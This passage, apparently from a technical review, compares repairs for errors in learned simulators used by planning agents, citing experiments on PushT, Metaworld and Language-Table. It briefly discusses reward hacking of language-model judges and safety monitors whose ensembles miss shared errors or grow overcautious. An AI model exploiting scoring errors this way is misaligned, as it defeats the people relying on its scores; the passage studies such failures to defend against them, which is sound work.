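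One test made the search four times larger. On PushT, the rank correlation between the change in predicted cost and the change in real cost was 0.51 for the first simulator and 0.24 for the second. On Metaworld, the correlations were close to zero. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with each simulator, but it lowered the real cost on only 48 tasks with the first and 53 with the second.

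Another test left out the simulator. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, the researchers retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences whose hand movements best matched the start and the goal, then executed the average of those sequences. This solved 127 tasks. When they instead used a simulator to choose one of the 30 sequences, they solved 84 or 87 tasks, depending on the simulator, although at least one of the 30 worked in 159 tasks.

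Averaging helps when the sequences scatter around a solution. If they share an error of 1 unit and also scatter with a standard deviation of 3, a sequence picked at random has an average squared error of 1 + 9 = 10, while the average of 30 sequences has 1 + 9/30 = 1.3. On Wall, where recorded paths go through the door at different times, averaging solved 3 of 64 tasks, while a search that started from recorded sequences solved 59. On Metaworld, averaging also depends on knowing where the hand should end up. Without that information, it solved 13 of the 168 tasks.

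To check that the pattern doesn't just reflect differences between tasks, the researchers degraded the DINO-WM simulator on PushT by storing its predictor's weights with fewer bits. They measured the share of scoring failures on 32 tasks and the success of both methods on 96 new ones.

| Precision | Failures due to scoring | Solved by search from recorded sequences | Solved by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
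| Full | 22% | 86 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 53 |

Jia and colleagues fixed a rule in advance: use averaging if scoring failures are at least as common as failures of averaging, and searching otherwise. Across both simulators and all five precisions, the rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always searching. Trying both methods on development tasks picked the same method as the rule in every setting where the researchers had run both. Choosing separately for each failure according to its label did slightly worse than the rule, repairing 277 of 446 failures instead of 287. The diagnosis explains why the better method changes and why a larger search helps little on Metaworld, but using it to choose a method works no better than trying both.

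## Which repairs work on which error

An engineer who knows which error misled the agent can rule out several repairs. Some repairs make the simulator more accurate, while others leave its errors in place and keep the agent away from plans where those errors are likely to be large. With the second kind, the agent also misses some good plans.

| Repair | Sampling noise | Patternless fixed error | Extrapolation error | Main cost |
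|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rollouts per plan | Reduces it | No effect | No effect | Computing time |
| Averaging an ensemble | Reduces it | Reduces the part the simulators don't share | Reduces it only where the simulators extrapolate differently | Training and running several simulators |
| Giving rare recordings more weight | No effect | Can increase it | Reduces it if some relevant recordings exist | Noisier training |
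| More recordings from the same source | No effect | Reduces it | Reduces it slowly, as rare cases turn up | Many recordings |
| New recordings of missing actions | No effect | Reduces it | Reduces it | Executing unfamiliar plans |
| Penalizing unfamiliar plans | Little effect | Little effect | Avoids it where the penalty detects it | Good unusual plans |
| Searching near a trusted policy | No effect | No effect | Avoids much of it | Good unusual plans |
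| Retraining on the planner's own plans | No effect | Reduces it for similar plans | Reduces it for similar plans | Executing plans that are likely to fail |

### A limit on regret from error and support

Kim and colleagues developed CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), a procedure for testing whether a simulator is fit for choosing between actions and selecting a repair if it isn't. The test uses an upper bound on regret that combines the simulator's error on its training data with how well those data cover the actions being compared.

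A case with two actions shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the planner takes action a when b is truly the best. Let P be an action's predicted value averaged over many rollouts, and let e be its true value minus P. Then

regret = T(b) − T(a) = [P(b) − P(a)] + [e(b) − e(a)].

The first bracket can't be positive if the planner takes the action with the highest prediction. For the second bracket, let ε be the root-mean-square of e over the training data. If an action makes up a share p of the data, its error can be at most ε/√p, because a larger one would push the average above ε on its own. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to both actions gives

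regret ≤ ε √(1/pₐ + 1/p_b).

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the recordings contain only these two actions. If b makes up 25% of the recordings, regret is at most 0.12. The limit rises to 0.23 at 5% and to 0.71 at 0.5%, though the simulator's average error is the same in all three cases. If the recordings never contain b, there is no limit.

Kim's team state the limit for planners that choose among many actions with different probabilities, and they leave the shared offset out of ε. Their planner is designed to favour recorded actions, so it does not always choose the action with the best prediction. They add the predicted value lost this way to the limit.

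Nobody knows in advance which action is best, so CURE's certificate compares the planner with each fixed action b in turn:

certificate for b = predicted advantage of the planner over b − ε × (difference in support)

The difference in support is the general form of the square-root term above. With a predicted advantage of 0.3, the example gives 0.18 if b makes up 25% of the recordings and −0.41 if it makes up 0.5%. The simulator passes if no certificate falls below a small negative tolerance.

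The main tests used Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table, here in a physics engine. The researchers varied support by making the recordings depart from a default action 25% of the time for high support, 5% for partial and 0.5% for low. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. When they applied the certificate to single decisions, 22% passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When they used a standard measure of video accuracy to choose the same share of decisions to trust, the trusted decisions had higher average regret than the others, 0.49 compared with 0.26.

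Part of that success comes from distinguishing high support, where 37% of decisions passed, from low support, where only 4% did. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 overall but −0.40 among the decisions of a single trained simulator. The certificate also needs a good estimate of ε, which comes from validation clips. If an action makes up 0.5% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 200 validation clips won't include it, leaving no direct evidence about that action in the estimate.

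### More rollouts and more candidates

Averaging 16 rollouts instead of using one cuts the standard deviation of sampling noise to a quarter and leaves fixed error unchanged. Kim and colleagues trained a simulator with extra weight on rare actions, and averaging lowered its regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial support. At low support, regret stayed above 0.68.

Extra rollouts are most useful for close decisions. CURE doubles the rollouts for actions whose predicted value is within 2ε of the best one, and repeats until one action is left or the computing budget runs out. If one of those actions has too little support, CURE collects new recordings instead.

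More candidates help if the search has been missing good plans and the simulator would rank those plans highly. At partial support, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.39 to 0.18 for the reweighted simulator and from 0.45 to 0.30 for the standard one. At low support, the standard simulator's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. The additional candidates probably included better actions, but the simulator couldn't rank them above worse ones.

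Jia and colleagues improved the candidates on PushT, where the search caused most failures, rather than the predictions. With the DINO-WM simulator, the usual cross-entropy method solved 62 of 96 problems. An improved version, which among other changes executes the best-scoring plan from any round, solved 71. Letting the planner also choose a recorded action sequence when the simulator scored it better raised the total to 82. With the JEPA-WM simulator, the three figures were 68, 78 and 87. The simulators did not change, so this repair addresses missing candidates but does not correct any of the four prediction errors.

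### Giving rare recordings more weight

Ordinary training counts every recording equally, so a simulator can score well by predicting the results of the default action accurately and those of rare actions badly. CURE's Upweight step counts rare actions more, as though the recordings had contained all actions equally often, and caps the largest weights. A further round of training shifts the weight towards the actions the planner chooses.

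At partial support on Language-Table, reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and the further round lowered it to 0.14. At low support, all three versions scored between 0.72 and 0.73.

Weighting rare recordings heavily makes the result depend on very few of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips show a rare action, and the engineer weights them to count for half of the total. The effective sample size, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², is then 190, which means the weighted clips determine an average about as precisely as 190 equally weighted ones. If only five clips show the action and they still count for half, the effective sample size falls to 20. Reweighting thus reduces extrapolation error but adds random noise, and it adds more noise when fewer clips show the action.

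Reweighting can help even at low support, where it lowered regret by 0.23 in a simulated ball-kicking task and by 0.13 on real videos of Language-Table. But it can do harm at high support. Averaged over four settings, reweighting alone raised regret there from 0.126 to 0.173, although the margin of error on the second figure is 0.05. CURE therefore keeps the ordinary simulator if a check on validation data favours it.

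Hansen and Wang found that their sampling by task, which has a similar effect, worked better than changing the weights in the training loss. Retraining the part of the simulator that predicts what happens next produced nearly all the improvement in how strongly predictions depended on the action. Retraining only the part that encodes and redraws images hardly changed that dependence.

### More data or different data

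More data of the same kind can help. When Kim and colleagues added 300 clips from the same source at low support, regret fell from 0.73 to 0.38. It fell to 0.29 when they used CURE to choose which actions to record. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from having more clips, and the choice of clips reduced regret by a further 0.09.

It is not obvious why the untargeted clips helped so much. If only 0.5% of them departed from the default action, 300 clips would include just one or two that did. The extra training may explain some of the improvement, or the simulator may have learned something from the default clips that carried over to other actions.

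The value of more data from one source generally depends on how often that source includes the missing action. An engineer who wants 100 examples of an action that makes up 0.5% of the recordings needs about 20,000 new clips from the same source, or 100 clips that target the action. If the source never includes the action, collecting more clips from it won't provide any examples. More recordings also can't correct an error that they all share, such as the wrong position labels in the Wall data.

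CURE calculates how many clips each action lacks. With n clips, K actions and a maximum weight M, an action should make up at least 1/(KM) of the data, so its deficit is

n × (1/(KM) − the action's share of the data), or zero if this is negative.

For example, with 10,000 clips, 20 actions and a maximum weight of 10, each action should have at least 50 clips, so an action with 10 clips has a deficit of 40. CURE then executes the underrepresented actions in proportion to their deficits.

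The researchers compared this rule with several others, always with 300 new clips:

| Which clips the researchers added | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Actions with the largest deficits | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the simulator ranked best in each scene | 0.34 |
| Actions about which the simulator was most uncertain | 0.38 |
| More from the original source | 0.38 |
| Actions drawn from the planner, which stays close to the original source | 0.41 |

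Choosing what to record by uncertainty did no better than collecting more of the same data, as one would expect if the simulator's uncertainty is low even when it is wrong about actions missing from its training data. Recording all actions equally did almost as well as CURE's rule, because nearly every action lacked data at low support. CURE's rule helped more when the researchers had to divide the clips among support levels. It reached a regret of 0.13 with 600 clips, while an even split needed 900.

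The new recordings have to include situations that matter for the task as well as broaden coverage. Recording 50 trajectories of random actions per task made Hansen and Wang's planner worse.

### What an ensemble can average away

An ensemble reduces an error to the extent that its members don't share it. If each of J simulators has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two simulators' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

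σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this formula for groups of language models that judge answers, but the algebra is the same for simulators. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a share of the standard deviation of one simulator's error.

| Correlation between errors | 3 simulators | 10 simulators | Unlimited number |
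|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.77 | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the correlation of 0.77 among three language models from different companies that forecast the answers to 568 questions. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could never bring that above 1.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. Neither result is about simulators, which could have a lower or higher correlation.

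Sampling noise is independent between simulators, so an ensemble reduces it as effectively as extra rollouts do. Part of the patternless fixed error comes from chance differences in training, such as the random initial settings, and an ensemble averages out that part too.

Extrapolation error is the hardest to remove by averaging simulators, because those trained on the same recordings tend to extend the same patterns beyond them, especially if they share an architecture. For instance, if 95% of the recordings end in success, every simulator will probably be biased towards showing success, and averaging five of them won't remove that bias.

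Comparing the simulators' scores can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three simulators score the cup toss at 88, 89 and 90. The toss may be worth 89, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it may be worth 5, with errors of 83, 84 and 85. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Distinguishing the cases requires executing the toss or getting other outside evidence.

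An ensemble helps when its simulators extrapolate differently. In the example of fast pushes, where the training data end at x = 2, suppose the simulators agree up to that point and then predict different slopes, with an average of 1. A cautious agent scores each plan by the average prediction minus the standard deviation between simulators. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 1.5, the score falls by 0.5 for each unit beyond 2, so the agent stops at x = 2. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the score still rises by 0.8 per unit, and the agent goes on to choose the worst plans.

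In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) describe an ensemble whose members confidently agreed on wrong predictions. They trained a simulator on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. A safety system was supposed to intervene when disagreement within the ensemble exceeded a threshold. The disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. An ensemble is unlikely to detect this kind of error, because the recordings contained no sign that the car could behave differently there.

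In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that during long rollouts in latent simulators, predicted states tended to drift back towards regions that the training data covered well. Disagreement therefore shrank while the predictions moved further from what really happened.

### How much caution added in CURE's tests

Despite these limits, a cautious ensemble came closest to CURE in Kim's comparison of decision rules. The ensemble ran ten simulators and scored each action by a lower bound on its value. The figures below are average regrets over four settings.

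| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulator | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Standard simulator, with 300 targeted clips at low support | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Worst of several rollouts | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Average of rollouts minus a multiple of their spread | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten simulators | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
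| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

According to the caption in Kim's paper, all of these methods had the 300 new clips at low support. This can't be true of the standard simulator in the top row. At partial and high support, where CURE didn't require any new clips, the standard simulator has exactly the same regret as the version with new clips, so the clips must explain the difference at low support. The caption also can't be true of the results with only reweighting (0.626), with only extra rollouts (0.646), or with every step of CURE except new data (0.605).

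If the caption and text are right, the cautious rules, by contrast, did have the clips, so the ensemble's 0.428 should be compared with 0.436, not 0.693. The difference from 0.436 is well within the margin of error. At partial support, the ensemble's 0.236 was about as good as the 0.240 from averaging 16 rollouts of one simulator, so its advantage over the standard simulator may come mostly from averaging rather than caution. At every support level, the two cautious rules that used a single simulator did slightly worse than the standard simulator with the same clips.

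Penalizing disagreement raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%, so caution can help more when a long search exploits an error. Kim's planner chose among a fixed set of actions and already favoured recorded ones, so a cautious rule had less to correct.

### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

A penalty for unfamiliarity doesn't need an ensemble. Yu and colleagues used one to stop best-of-N selection from getting worse as N grew, in their tests with a scoring model for language-model answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the scoring model's internal features for typical answers. The network does badly on answers unlike those it learned from, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, and the adjusted score is

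original score − λ × (error of the small network).

The table shows accuracy when each method chose among 512 answers.

| Problems | Original score | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training questions the small network had learned from. But on the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the scoring model worked better than combining typicality with the score. The penalty helped on those sets mainly by overruling a score that had begun to make the choices worse, so these results give little evidence of how well it would work with a score that is accurate on most plans.

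A penalty of this kind treats good and bad unfamiliar plans alike. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 70 and the simulator scores an unfamiliar one at 90. The unfamiliar plan is worth 90 if the simulator is right and 5 if it is wrong. Trying it is better on average only if the simulator is right more than 76% of the time, so a penalty above 20 points is sensible if such predictions often fail. If the best familiar plan is worth only 30, the threshold drops to 29%, and the same caution makes the agent miss many good plans.

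Yu's team similarly argue that keeping the whole distribution of chosen answers close to the original model, as an earlier method does, rules out better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their penalty varies by answer, which helps if the small network's error is larger for the answers the scoring model misjudges. When they replaced the scoring model's features with a random network's, the best final accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9%, so a general measure of novelty worked less well than one tied to the scoring model. The round-trip check is even more specific, since it penalizes a plan only when its actions don't match the predicted movement.

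The safety system that failed with the slippery car was instead too cautious in a harder task, in which a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the simulator's predictions and delayed its camera images. The system had the fewest accidents of the five methods they tested, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled without finishing the task.

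In Cao and Bansal's alternative, the robot measures the error directly by comparing the predicted state at each step with the one inferred from the new camera image. It keeps a record of recent errors and chooses a distance that would have covered about 80% of them. It then considers all states within that distance of its next prediction and acts as if the most dangerous one were the true state. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the car steered away from the obstacle. In the arm task, this method had far fewer accidents than the methods without an unfamiliarity alarm, and it stalled less than the one with the alarm.

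A repair that compares the simulation with reality during execution can only react to errors that have already occurred. It would help a robot that starts to push a cup and finds the table more slippery than expected, but it gives no warning about a toss, because the comparison begins after the cup has left the gripper.

Both main forms of caution come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting. Around 2020, researchers found that learned policies drifted towards actions whose value the recordings couldn't establish. Some methods, such as MOPO and MOReL, penalized uncertain predictions, while others, such as BCQ and TD3+BC, kept the policy close to the recorded actions. Kim and colleagues tested four early methods of the second kind, whose regrets at low support ranged from 0.656 to 0.909, all worse than the cautious rules in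 the table above.

### Searching near a trusted policy

Another way to avoid extrapolation error is to restrict which plans the search can propose. One common rule, which Kim's planner uses, multiplies the probability that a trusted policy gives a plan by e^(P/β), where P is the plan's predicted value. A larger β gives the policy more influence relative to the simulator.

For example, suppose the policy proposes a standard grip half of the time and an unusual plan once in a thousand times, and the simulator predicts a 60% success rate for the grip and 90% for the unusual plan. Between the two, the agent picks the unusual plan only 4% of the time with β = 0.1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.03. These percentages are the same whether or not the 90% is correct, so a β that protects the agent from an overrated plan also makes it pass over a real improvement that the policy proposes just as rarely.

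*Back on Track* searches for better movements only when a monitor estimates that a robot's policy has stopped making progress. The search starts from the policy's next ten movements. It changes them only along the 13 directions, out of 60, that account for 98% of the variation in recorded movements. The robot executes a few of the resulting movements, and then the policy resumes control.

Over 3,000 paired trials in a physics engine, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The system rescued 369 runs, about 45% of those that would have failed, and ruined 102, about 5% of those that would have succeeded. On one task, the simulator showed the gripper holding a thin wine bottle that it had not grasped. As a result, the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over, and success on that task fell by one percentage point.

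On four of the tasks, the system succeeded 80.9% of the time when its changes were restricted to the recorded directions, compared with 76.2% when it made smooth random changes instead. But the benefit of this restriction depends on how varied the recordings are. When the researchers left out human demonstrations and used only the policy's own attempts, the gain on a drawer-opening task dropped from 27 points to about 15. They attribute this to the narrower range of recorded actions.

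Couso Coddou and colleagues restrict the planner's proposals without using a policy. Their Skill-JEPA system learns codes for short action sequences, and a decoder turns each code into movements that suit the current situation. Training makes the codes for recorded movements follow the normal distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates. For the quadruped, a random code then produces something like a step instead of a twitch.

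They prove that the simulator's average error on these first candidates is at most

its average error on the training data + B√(D/2),

where B is the largest possible error and D measures how far the distribution of recorded codes is from the planner's. If D is 0.001, the second term is about 2% of B. If D is 3.5, the term is larger than B, so the limit is no use.

Average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42% to 62% across four tasks and three kinds of simulator. In the quadruped's maze, success on goals two cells away rose from 0.4% to 38%. To test whether the match between the distributions caused these gains, the researchers left out the part of training that produces it. The codes then did no better than raw actions on one task and clearly worse on three. With matched codes, the simulator's error was about the same on recorded movements but usually much lower on the planner's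 candidates.

However, a decoder that has learned only walking is unlikely to produce a jump, even if a jump would be the best plan.

### Training on the planner's own plans

Engineers can also use the planner to find the simulator's errors and then correct them. They run the planner, execute its plans in the reference environment, add the real outcomes to the training data and retrain the simulator. The new data covers the states that the plans reach, including those no demonstrator would visit.

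Agrawal and colleagues tested this with gradient-based planners. They also tried a method that needs no executions. For each recorded step, it looks for the small change to the action and starting features that most increases the simulator's error, then trains the simulator to predict the recorded outcome despite that change.

| Task | Success before | After training on executed plans | After training on altered recordings |
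|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |

Executing the plans helped on only one of the three tasks. The researchers conclude that missing data was not the main problem for these planners, since even a tiny error can mislead them if its slope is steep. The altered recordings made the predicted cost change more smoothly, while the executed plans hardly affected its smoothness.

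Training on altered recordings introduces some error of its own, because the recorded outcome isn't quite right for a changed action. If the changes are too large, the simulator learns to ignore differences that matter, and the researchers found that success can fall. The result may also not carry over to the cross-entropy method, which doesn't use gradients.

Real results from top-rated plans were more useful where a search had settled on one mistake, such as the overrated change to NanoChat's training in Lin and colleagues' experiment. In Kim's tests, recording the action that the simulator ranked best lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.34, and CURE's rule lowered it slightly more. Recording the top-ranked action corrects overrated actions, but an underrated one may never rank high enough to be tried.

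The biggest drawback is executing plans that are likely to fail. In a physics engine, a failed toss wastes a little computing time, but on a real robot it can break the cup or injure someone.
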